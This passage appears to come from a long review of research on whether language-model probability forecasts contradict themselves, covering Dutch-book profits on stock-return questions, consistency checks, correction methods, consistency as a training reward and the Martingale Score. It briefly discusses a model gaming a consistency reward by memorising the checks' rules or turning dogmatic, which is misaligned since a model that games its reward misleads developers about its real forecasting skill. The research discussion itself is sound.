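These bets use three units of stake, so the profit per unit is 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011. Because the profit is divided by the number of units staked, a contradiction spread over several events produces less profit per unit than a contradiction of the same size between two events.

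### Fifteen models and the stock market

For the full experiment, Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. The models were given the stock's last 60 daily returns, in units of their standard deviation, but not the company's name. Cut-offs at −1, 0 and 1 divided the next day's return into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the models were asked about each event in a fresh session, as if by a different user. Including the variations below, the study collected 365,100 answers.

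The 15 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent, with a mean guaranteed profit of 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least, with 0.199. A model would produce a profit of 0.002 if its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to 100.4%, and 0.199 if they added up to about 140%. Accuracy varied far less than coherence, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

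Even the best model's contradictions were too large to be rounding errors. Rounding to four decimal places, as the prompt required, can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The profit from GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions exceeded 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six.

Random variation doesn't explain the contradictions either. GPT-OSS-120B answered every question five times, and 95% of its answers were identical on all five runs. Averaging the five answers before looking for a Dutch book made the forecasts only slightly more coherent, because there was little randomness to remove. The model would have done extremely well on a test that only repeated each question, even though its steady answers contradicted each other.

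The test also works on distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked for the stock's return on a single day 2, 5 or 10 years later, on the assumption that the stock would still be trading. The mean profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are three to four times the next-day figure, but they don't rise with the horizon, and the prompt was longer and more complicated. A calibration test of the 10-year forecasts would have to wait until 2035. But daily returns ten years from now may well follow much the same pattern as today's, so these questions are probably easier than most about the distant future.

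### What made the contradictions worse

Most of the follow-up experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B and the 14 questions about the next day. They changed what the prompt contained or how many questions it included.

| Change to the prompt | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| States how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tells the model to count them itself and start from the proportions | Much higher |
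| Names the company | Slightly higher |
| Names the company and adds a news headline | Much higher |
| Asks about an event and its negation together | Lower |
| Asks about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Asks all 14 questions together | Almost zero |

The first two rows seem to conflict, since both encourage the model to use past frequencies. Andrews and Sarkar don't explain the difference, but the model may be miscounting. If it counts 11 returns in a range in one session and 13 in another, it starts from different base rates, whereas a prompt that supplies the count gives every session the same base rate. A headline could also make forecasts inconsistent if the model judges its importance differently each time. Starting from a base rate is usually good advice for a single forecast, so a prompt that improves accuracy might still make a set of forecasts less coherent.

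Questions that link two events also increased the profit. When the researchers added 16 questions about two stocks together, such as whether both would rise by at least one standard deviation, to questions about each stock, the profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can never reduce the profit, so they also compared sets of equal size. In the linked sets, the probability that stock A falls sharply had to equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. The other sets had the same number of questions but one fewer equation to satisfy. The profit was 0.0010 higher in the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison across two days. If the model made errors of the same size on every question, the set with more equations would still expose more of them, so these results don't show that the model found linked questions harder.

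Irrelevant remarks produced the most troubling results. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and most of these notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent. They included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and notes about a phone battery at 70%, fear of what the stock might do and savings invested in the company. The two worst were a note that the person felt optimistic and one that read "my gut says the probability is around 70%". The strongest effects were about tenfold.

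A number in the prompt can make a model's forecasts contradict each other. Suppose a model would give an event 30% and its negation 70%, but mentioning 70% in the prompt moves every answer a quarter of the way towards that number. The first answer rises to 40% and the second stays at 70%, so they add up to 110%.

Whether a remark is irrelevant can be debatable. Andrews and Sarkar concede that optimism about a stock may have a basis, in which case the forecast should perhaps change. Testers would have to settle that question before testing wording stability, but not before testing coherence. If the optimism is evidence of a rise, the model should raise the probability of a rise and lower the probability of a fall by the same amount, so its answers will still be coherent.

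These results cover only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, and one kind of question, stock returns. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, and the others might react differently to the same changes. Stock returns are also unusual because the prompt included 60 past examples of the quantity to forecast, which nobody could provide for a war or an election.

### One conversation or many

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in forecasts of political, economic and other events, using questions from ForecastBench. They wrote ten sets of questions for each of three rules, which cover negations, stricter and looser versions of a condition, and rewordings. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. These are some of Gemini's answers in separate chats, with the guaranteed profit calculated as above:

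| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% | 0.10 |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% | 0.115 |
| Will a conflict between India and Pakistan cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 0.035 |

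In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. When the same questions were asked in a single conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 3 of its 30 sets and Gemma in only one.

The figure for separate chats probably overstates the problem. A mismatch of one point counts as much as one of 30 points, and each probability comes from a single run at a temperature of 0.7, so some of the mismatches may be chance. A few of the questions also lack the logical relation that the test assumes. One pair asks whether Elon Musk will "be removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on January 1, 2027. If he resigns, the answer to both could be no, so a coherent forecaster's probabilities could add up to less than 100%. The ranges of stock returns don't have this problem because their relations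 are purely numerical. Neither objection applies to the Donbas answers, where the probability that should be lower is 20 points higher.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting set of beliefs to draw on in each new chat. The near-zero profit when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions together supports the first claim.

But coherence within a conversation doesn't make the forecasts more trustworthy if the model fits later answers to the first one. Suppose Gemini starts with the first Taiwan question and answers 35%. It will probably then give the negation about 65%. If it starts with the negation and answers 88%, it will probably give the blockade about 12%. Both conversations would be coherent, but they would give users very different estimates of the risk. To detect this inconsistency, a tester would have to ask the questions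 in both orders, in separate conversations.

Some forecasting systems create the same problem by dividing a question among several models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of which sector would produce the largest stock-market debut by an American AI start-up in 2026. Four models each estimated the chance for one sector, without the information that the four sectors covered every possibility. Their estimates added up to 250%. If a ticket pays $1 when its sector wins, a bettor who sold a quarter of a ticket on each sector at those odds would collect 62.5 cents and pay out 25, for a guaranteed profit of 37.5 cents.

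Better models reduced the size of these contradictions but not their frequency. Kotawala divided 67 Polymarket questions with several possible answers among four models, in four random ways each. With a group of mostly small models, 94% of the combined forecasts were incoherent. With a stronger group that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the share was 98%, though the average distance from the nearest coherent forecast fell by 39%. (This distance combines the changes to all the forecasts, so it isn't comparable with the profits above.)

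On a separate set of 100 such questions, showing each model the full list of possible answers cut the average distance from 0.235 to 0.090. Simple arithmetic can reduce the distance to zero. In the start-up example, the total is 150 points too high, so subtracting 37.5 points from each of the four answers makes them coherent, as long as none falls below zero. The correction adds no information about the start-ups, and a user who saw only the corrected numbers wouldn't know how incoherent the original ones were.

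### Which questions to ask

Any single probability is coherent, so the result of a test depends on which other questions the tester asks. Kauk's models gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. That estimate can't contradict anything until the same models also estimate a related probability, such as the risk before 2050 or the risk from one particular cause. A guarantee that no contradiction remains covers only the answers the tester has collected.

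In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions, some of which took two steps. A two-step question might be "Who is the mayor of the city where Einstein was born?" Anyone who can answer that can also answer "Who is the mayor of Ulm?", so the model should be at least as confident about the Ulm question. Its stated confidence broke this rule only about 5% of the time.

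That result looks good, but the model claimed to be almost certain of nearly everything, and two answers of 100% can't be in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues revealed the problem with a different test. They sampled 16 answers to each question and added up the model's stated confidence in each distinct answer. On average, the total differed from 100% by about 500 percentage points.

They also measured confidence as the share of the 16 runs that gave the same answer. This measure was much better calibrated, but it was lower on the easier question 31% of the time. Part of that is probably chance, since a share near one half has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points over 16 runs.

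Andrews proposes testing a model's choices as well as its stated probabilities. The simplest version tests purchases. Suppose a model buys basket A when it could have afforded basket B, and later buys B when A would have been cheaper. No fixed set of preferences explains both purchases. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives an exact test for such contradictions over any number of purchases, just as de Finetti's does for probabilities. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, though each choice involved only two goods.

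A harder version would test forecasts and choices together. The model would repeatedly divide a sum of money among assets at different prices, with each asset paying out only if a particular event happens. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the conditions under which all these choices fit one set of probabilities and one attitude to risk. The test could reveal that a model's investments don't fit any fixed set of forecasts, even if its stated forecasts are coherent. Andrews found no published test of this kind on a language model.

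He adds that a tester should keep the model in one role, because it isn't clear that a model asked to answer as a weather forecaster and then as a farmer should give the same probabilities.

### How much error do contradictions reveal?

A guaranteed profit sets a minimum for the error, and the real error may be much larger. Measuring the difference requires questions with known probabilities, which Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, created by inventing 1,000 small worlds. In one, there are 240 objects in four groups of 67, 85, 9 and 79. The prompt also gives the probability of a certain observation for an object from each group: 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2. Given that observation, the chance that the object belongs to one of the first two groups is

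(67 × 1/2 + 85 × 9/10) / (67 × 1/2 + 85 × 9/10 + 9 × 1 + 79 × 1/2) = 110 / 158.5 = 0.694

They put this question to Jev, an online service that returns probabilities for use in decisions. It gave 0.84 when they asked for the probability of the event and 0.97 when they asked it to choose between the event and its negation. If q is the right probability, the average error of two such answers p and p′ is

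(|p − q| + |p′ − q|) / 2 = |p − p′| / 2 + distance from q to the range between p and p′

The average error here is 0.211. Half the gap between the two answers makes up 0.065 of this, and the other 0.146 is the distance from 0.694 to 0.84. A user who saw both answers but didn't know the right one could detect only the 0.065, or 31% of the error. Across the four systems in the study, such disagreement revealed between 11% and 52% of the average error.

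The disagreement can still affect decisions. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1 and declining costs 10 cents, so answering is worthwhile only with at least 90% confidence. A user who got a probability of 0.84 would decline, but one who got 0.97 would answer yes and have a 31% chance of being wrong. Chen and Li found that in 33% of the worlds, the form of the request changed which action was best according to Jev's own probabilities.

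The study also includes an extreme example of a reliable but incoherent forecaster. A version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, gave exactly the same probability whenever the researchers repeated a question, but its probabilities for an event and its negation added up to 180% on average instead of 100%. The researchers calculated these figures from the model's token probabilities rather than asking it to state a number. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" and their labels cut the excess from 80 points to 44, so the layout of the options caused much of the contradiction.

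A forecaster can be badly wrong without contradicting itself, like the dogmatist who is certain that all stock prices will rise by 150%. Less absurd forecasts can also be consistent but wrong. If someone used a spreadsheet to calculate the 14 probabilities from the past returns of the wrong stock, they would be consistent with each other and the guaranteed profit would be zero, a better result than any of the 15 models achieved.

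This matters for Andrews and Sarkar's proposal to reward models during training for leaving no guaranteed profit. The reward would need no outcomes, so developers could use it on questions that will take decades to resolve. But a model could get the full reward by becoming dogmatic, so Andrews recommends such rewards only alongside other training signals. Training a model this way would also make a low profit weaker evidence that the model had worked out its forecasts from a consistent view of the world.

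## Are more consistent forecasters also more accurate?

A forecaster can be consistent and still wrong, but consistent forecasters might be right more often than inconsistent ones. If so, a tester could compare two AI systems on questions about 2040 by measuring how much each contradicts itself, without waiting for outcomes.

Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (ICLR 2025). They also wrote 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them, which anyone can run on a new model without waiting for the questions to resolve.

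### Ten checks on the models of 2024

To compare consistency with accuracy, Paleka and colleagues used questions with known answers. They took 242 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write another 1,000 from news articles. All of them resolved after the models' training data ended. From these they built groups of logically related questions and put each question separately to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They tested some of the models both with and without instructions to reason step by step.

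Like Andrews and Sarkar, they measured a contradiction by the profit it guarantees to a bettor, but their bettor trades with a market maker that changes its price after each trade. Moving the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. If a model gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 × ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

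For answers of 50% and 60%, the profit is −2 × ln(0.447 + 0.548), or about 0.01. The bettor earns it by moving the two prices to about 45% and 55%. Paleka and colleagues based their threshold on this example, so a model fails a check if the profit is 0.01 or more.

The formula penalises contradictions more heavily near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they guarantee a profit of 0.057, almost six times as much. A 1% chance that the event won't happen implies odds of 99 to 1 that it will, while 89% implies odds of only 8 to 1.

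OpenAI's o1-mini was one of the best reasoning models at the time, yet it failed the paraphrase check on 56% of the pairs built from platform questions and 53% of those built from news. A pair failed if its two answers differed by at least about ten points near the middle of the scale, or about five near the bottom. Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the study didn't estimate how much each forecaster varied between runs. But chance alone would make half the pairs near 50% fail only if the model's answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 10 points across runs.

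The table shows how the average profit on each check correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that forecasters with smaller contradictions tended to be more accurate. The last column is derived from the rules and shows whether a forecaster that answers 50% to everything would pass.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | Fails |
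| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | Fails |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Passes |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | Passes |
| If A implies B, P(A) is no higher than P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Passes |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | Fails |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Passes |
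| P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Passes |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Passes |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional-probability check in the top row was the best guide to accuracy on platform questions and the second best on news questions. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins. It should then give a 20% chance that the party does both, the product of the two. A forecaster that always answers 50% breaks this rule badly, because it should give the combined event 25%. The guaranteed profit under this check's formula is 0.069, seven times the threshold.

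Paleka and colleagues point out that the same forecaster would pass the checks on negation, paraphrase and weighted averages. By the arithmetic in the table, it passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. A check may be a better guide to accuracy when a forecaster can't pass it by staying close to 50%, though one of those three had a correlation of only 0.20 on platform questions.

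### Better models may simply be better at both

The correlations are based on few data points. The published scatter plots show 14 forecasters for the platform questions and 12 for the news questions, and several of them are the same model with a different prompt. Even if all the forecasters were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.06 to 0.85 for the paraphrase correlation of 0.57, and about −0.77 to 0.27 for the negation correlation of −0.36. The negation correlation is therefore weak evidence that consistency on negations goes with worse forecasts.

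A bigger problem is that a more capable model may both forecast better and contradict itself less, even if neither causes the other. To gauge this, Paleka and colleagues compared Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The correlation was 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. The ten consistency checks together reached 0.62 and 0.49, so they predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than an exam that contains no forecasting. The conditional-probability check, the best of the ten, did much better than the exam, but choosing it after seeing the results exaggerates how well it would do on other models.

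The correlation was much stronger in the stock-return experiment by Andrews and Sarkar. Across their 15 models, the rank correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The models were close in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed in accuracy by more than chance would explain, while 101 pairs did in coherence. A test of coherence can therefore separate models that a test of accuracy can't, which would be useful if differences in coherence reliably reflected differences in forecasting skill.

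The training data for several of these models may have covered the period they had to forecast. A model that had memorized what a stock did would give probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so it would be accurate and coherent without any skill at forecasting. Andrews and Sarkar note that memorization could affect the accuracy scores, though it can't have helped GPT-OSS-120B, which came out before the period began. The prompts hid the company's name but showed the dates, and a model might have memorized that the whole market fell on a particular day.

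### Are a model's more consistent forecasts more accurate?

Someone using a single model usually wants to know which of its forecasts to trust. A correlation between consistency and accuracy across models can't show this, because a model may not make its largest errors on the questions where it contradicts itself most.

When a test set mixes easy and hard questions, the less consistent forecasts can be the more accurate ones. Suppose a model gives 97% to a nearly certain event and 8% to its negation. The guaranteed profit is 0.013, so the model fails the check, but if the event happens, the squared error of the 97% forecast is only 0.0009. On a coin toss, the same model gives 50% to heads and 50% to tails, which passes the check but has a squared error of 0.25. A fair comparison would need questions of similar difficulty. An appendix to the paper by Paleka and colleagues describes how to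 generate checks around a single question, which would provide the consistency scores for such a comparison.

Researchers can also change a model's forecasting ability and see whether its consistency changes too. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, reinforcement learning on forecasting questions made Qwen3-8B somewhat more consistent, though not on every rule. Its total guaranteed profit on the checks that resolve by 2028 fell by 15%. The profit fell by 75% on the check that limits the probability of two events both happening and by 67% on implications, but it rose on negations. Another measure compares each contradiction with the random error expected from a forecaster that simulates the future many times. By that measure, the overall reduction was only 4%.

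### Does removing contradictions improve a forecast?

If the forecasts in a set contradict one another, moving them to the nearest coherent set lowers their total squared error whatever happens. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a proof that slightly extends a 2009 result. It shows that the total falls by at least the squared distance the forecasts move. For answers of 50% to an event and 60% to its negation, the nearest coherent pair is 45% and 55%:

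| Outcome | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |

The total squared error falls by 0.005 in both cases, but a single forecast can still get worse. The forecast for the event has moved from 50% to 45%, so if the event happens, its squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.3025. A user who wanted only that forecast would then have been better off with the original 50%, even though it contradicted the other forecast.

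The theorem also explains part of the link between coherence and accuracy in the stock-return experiment, because both measures use the same 14 forecasts. Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean guaranteed profit of 0.199, so correcting its contradictions would have lowered its Brier score by at least 0.199²/14, or 0.003, which is about 15% of the gap between the best and worst models. For the more coherent models, the guaranteed improvement is negligible.

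The idea of correcting contradictions is older than language models. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a study by Osherson and Vardi in which removing the contradictions from each human judge's forecasts made the forecasts more accurate. Combining a panel's corrected forecasts improved accuracy further. The theorem guaranteed part of this result, since moving a judge's forecasts to the nearest coherent set can't raise their Brier score. But accuracy also improved on other measures, which the theorem doesn't cover.

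A bolder use of coherence would be to give more weight to the judges who contradict themselves least. This would help only if those judges were already more accurate, and an improvement in accuracy from correcting every judge's contradictions doesn't show that they were. The weighting would also favour anyone who answers 50% to everything, unless some of the questions made those answers contradict each other.

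Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster to see whether corrections would help a language model. For each question, the system writes a related one, such as the negation, and puts both to GPT-4o-mini. It then replaces the first answer with the consistent probability that the bettor in their formula would choose. The system can repeat this by correcting forecasts that it has already corrected, or by using several related questions in turn. These are the results on news questions after four rounds:

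| Rule used for the correction | Profit on that rule | Average profit on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation, then paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Weighted averages | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction worked on the rule it used, but the forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. Correcting negations removed about nine-tenths of the contradictions on that check, yet it increased the average over all ten and made the Brier score worse. GPT-4o-mini was probably worse at negated questions. One round of correction gave a Brier score of 0.204, and if combining two answers gives 0.204 when one of them scores 0.185, the other must score about 0.223 or worse. (This is approximate because the system averages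 the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities.)

The versions based on paraphrases and weighted averages improved the Brier score, but they also combined several answers to related questions, and averaging often improves forecasts even when nobody checks them for contradictions. Across the five rows, the average profit on all ten checks tracks the Brier score fairly closely, while the profit on a single check tracks it poorly. This is weak evidence because it comes from five versions of one small model, but it suggests that a tester should use many different checks.

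Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, separated the effects of averaging and consistency more clearly. They had GPT-5.1 answer 1,587 ForecastBench questions, published between May and July 2026, with a search tool. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, including the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of stricter or looser versions. GPT-5.1 answered these too. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, then read all the forecasts for a question and its related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and revised each forecast. The researchers had trained it on earlier questions to lower the Brier score and reduce contradictions without moving too far from the original forecasts.

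They compared this method with several simpler ones. The last column shows the change in contradictions between forecasts that should add up to 100%.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs of the original question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | −100% |
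| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Of the four methods compared, the two that removed every contradiction were the least accurate. One of them slightly improved the forecasts' accuracy, and the other reduced it. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more, though it left more than half the contradictions in place.

The trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7% when it couldn't see the reasoning, about the same improvement that simple arithmetic achieved without any training. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the evidence in the reasoning. If GPT-5.1 finds an important news report for one question but misses it for another, the contradiction between its answers can draw attention to the report, but the trained model still has to read the report to know which answer to change.

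### Consistency as a training signal

Ordinary training does little to make a language model consistent across prompts. Dragonevskiy illustrates this with two equally prolific authors, one who always asserts a claim and one who always denies it. Suppose the first wrote 60% of the formal text in the training data and 40% of the informal text. A model that predicts text perfectly would then assert the claim with 60% probability after a formal prompt and 40% after an informal one. Both are correct predictions of what an author would write, but they contradict each other as answers to a user's question. More text of the same kind would not remove the contradiction, because the claim really is asserted more often in the formal text than in the informal text.

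Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to avoid contradictions. Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters), training them against a program that searched for bets guaranteed to profit from their inconsistencies. The profit from contradictory answers to a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Adding a reward for calibration on questions with known answers prevented the collapse without reducing accuracy. Even then, the largest model achieved some of its consistency by being almost completely certain on most questions.

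Penalizing contradictions is most attractive where people can't agree on the right answers. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld proposes using consistency to evaluate, and perhaps eventually to train, a model's reasoning about philosophy. For example, philosophers disagree about whether insects are conscious, so nobody can score a model's answer directly. But they would agree that two equivalent versions of the question should get the same answer, and a model can write such versions automatically.

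Oesterheld tested this idea with a dataset in which models rate critiques of arguments on conceptual subjects. He compared models' errors in ranking the critiques with their inconsistency across 398 reworded critiques. Each model rated each version 20 to 40 times, and he subtracted the part of the difference in ratings that random variation would produce. He also divided by how much the model's ratings varied across the whole dataset, because otherwise a model that gave every critique the same rating would look perfectly consistent.

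Across 32 models, inconsistency and ranking errors had a correlation of 0.38, which falls to 0.19 if one extremely inconsistent model is included. A commenter on the post expects that general ability explains much of the link, since more capable models are more consistent when a question is rephrased. Oesterheld also tested individual models while varying the prompt and temperature. The correlation was 0.24 across 116 combinations for GPT-5 Nano, but only 0.03 across 105 combinations for Claude Haiku 3, an older model.

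A correlation of 0.24 across 116 combinations is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is too weak to help much in choosing between two prompts. If both measures followed a normal distribution, the more consistent of two random prompts would be the more accurate one about 58% of the time. The true correlation may be stronger, because random error in each prompt's scores weakens the measured one.

Even a strong correlation between consistency and accuracy might not hold once developers train models to be consistent. Without such training, some models may contradict themselves less because they reason better. But a model rewarded for consistency can earn the reward just by learning the particular rules in the test. Paleka and colleagues raise this objection to using their own checks as a reward. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less informative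 once people treat it as a target.

They suggest choosing the checks at random for each question, or training a second model to find checks that the forecaster will fail. Either approach would make it harder for the forecaster to memorize a few rules, but it could still become dogmatic, so developers would still need some questions with known answers.

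## Can the reasoning behind a forecast be judged?

Most forecasting systems write out their reasoning before they give a number, and a user who can't check the number may hope to check the reasoning instead. Suppose a model starts at 60%, writes five paragraphs and ends at 80%. The user could follow how the number moved, or read the paragraphs for good and bad arguments. A researcher with access to the model's internals could also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while it processes the text. These three checks can give different results. For example, a model can write five sensible paragraphs that have no effect on its final forecast.

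### Predictable revisions

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance today and will read a report about it tomorrow that is equally likely to contain good or bad news. If good news would raise the forecast to 90% and bad news would lower it to 50%, then 70% is reasonable because it is the average of the two. But if bad news would leave the forecast at 70%, the average would be 80%, so today's forecast should have been 80%.

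This follows from the rules of probability. If the report can turn out in several ways, and way e has probability P(e), then

P(A) = Σ P(e) × P(A if e)

The left side is today's forecast, and each P(A if e) is the forecast after reading that version of the report. The average revision must therefore be zero, given everything the forecaster knows today. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. This condition is a form of coherence that applies to one forecast over time instead of to separate questions.

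The condition also applies when a model reasons without new evidence. If the model can predict that another page of reasoning would raise its forecast by five points on average, it should add the five points now.

The direction of the most likely revision can still be predictable. If a volcano has a 10% chance of erupting this month, the forecast will fall slightly on almost every day without an eruption and jump to 100% if one occurs. Across many such forecasts, the small falls and rare jumps average out to zero. So a steady drift on one question doesn't show that anything is wrong. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) gave models the news available at 11 points early in the 2026 Middle East conflict, and found that the models went from expecting rapid containment to describing a long war. That shift would be a fault only if models made it across many crises, including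 those that ended quickly.

### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the condition into a test that needs no outcomes. They collect many forecasts before and after some reasoning and fit a straight line:

revision = M × earlier forecast + constant + error

If the condition holds, the slope M is zero. A positive M means that high forecasts tend to rise and low ones to fall, regardless of the reasoning in between. This is the pattern that He and colleagues call "belief entrenchment", and they use M to score it.

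They tested models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, on three kinds of question. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, with no special prompt, a prompt to doubt their first opinion, or a prompt to argue only for it. GPT-4o then read each text and assigned a probability after every step. These are the average scores for step-by-step reasoning:

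| Questions | Average score per step |
|---|---|
| Events on Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.037 |
| Whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper | 0.086 |
| Opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 |

The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type. A score of 0.037 means the gap between high and low forecasts grows by 3.7% with each step, so groups of forecasts that start at 60% and 40% would be about 29 points apart after ten steps. The average for event forecasts falls to about 0.025 when the prompt that told models to argue only for their first opinion is excluded. When copies of a model debated event questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

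On event questions, setups with larger scores had worse Brier scores. A setup with a score of zero typically did slightly better than answering 50% to everything, and one with a score of 0.04 did slightly worse. He et al. found no such link for the conference papers and attribute its absence to noise in acceptance decisions. They describe the effect on event forecasts as causal, but their evidence is a correlation across setups. Controlling for the model and prompt strengthens the case but doesn't prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

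A positive score can also have causes other than entrenchment. In the election example, the average of two wordings gave 70% to parties that won 90% of the time and 30% to parties that won 10% of the time. Reasoning that corrected these forecasts to 90% and 10% would produce a score of 1, which looks like extreme entrenchment even though the forecasts improved. A positive score shows that either the earlier forecasts were too cautious or the later ones were too extreme, and we need outcomes to tell which. In the data from He and colleagues, revisions moved slightly towards the right answer on average, so the reasoning wasn't purely harmful.

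A score of zero doesn't guarantee that revisions are unpredictable either. If reasoning raised every forecast by ten points on average, the constant in the equation would absorb the whole shift and the slope would be zero. The forecaster who moves from 70% to either 90% or 70% could pass in this way. A test by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin would catch that case. If revisions average zero, the squared size of the revision must on average equal the fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p):

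average of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′)

For a forecast of probability p, the average squared change should equal the average fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). If a 70% forecast is equally likely to move to 90% or 50%, both are 0.04. If it is equally likely to move to 90% or stay at 70%, the average squared change is 0.02 and the average fall in uncertainty is 0.06, so the forecaster moved too little for the certainty gained. If the squared change is larger, the forecaster swings back and forth without learning much. A forecaster who never revises passes both tests.

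Both tests assume that the forecasts are measured exactly. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies them to AI agents, points out that random errors in the measured probabilities bias the results, and that neither original method corrects for this. If an earlier forecast is measured too high, the next revision will look like a fall, which lowers the Martingale Score. For forecasts with a standard deviation of 20 points and independent measurement errors of 4 points, the score would be too low by about 0.04, enough to cancel out the average score found on event questions.

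The way GPT-4o assigned the probabilities could push the score in the other direction. It received all the steps of a text at once, so the later steps may have influenced its numbers for the earlier ones. That would make the earlier numbers resemble the later ones and produce a positive score without any entrenchment. In a check by He and colleagues, other models and two people mostly agreed with GPT-4o's numbers, but they did the same task and could share the bias. Because the numbers are GPT-4o's estimates from reading the text, the test measures how one-sided the written reasoning is. The forecast of the model that wrote the text may have moved differently.

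The experiment included no evidence beyond what was in the prompt. When new information arrives, models may revise their forecasts too little or too much. Li and colleagues' paper on the Middle East conflict cites an earlier finding that models revise too little. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for Qwen3-32B on series of numbers, using a test that requires known outcomes. After the model revised a forecast upward, the new forecast tended to be too high, which means the model overreacted to the latest value.

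### Stable answers without calibration

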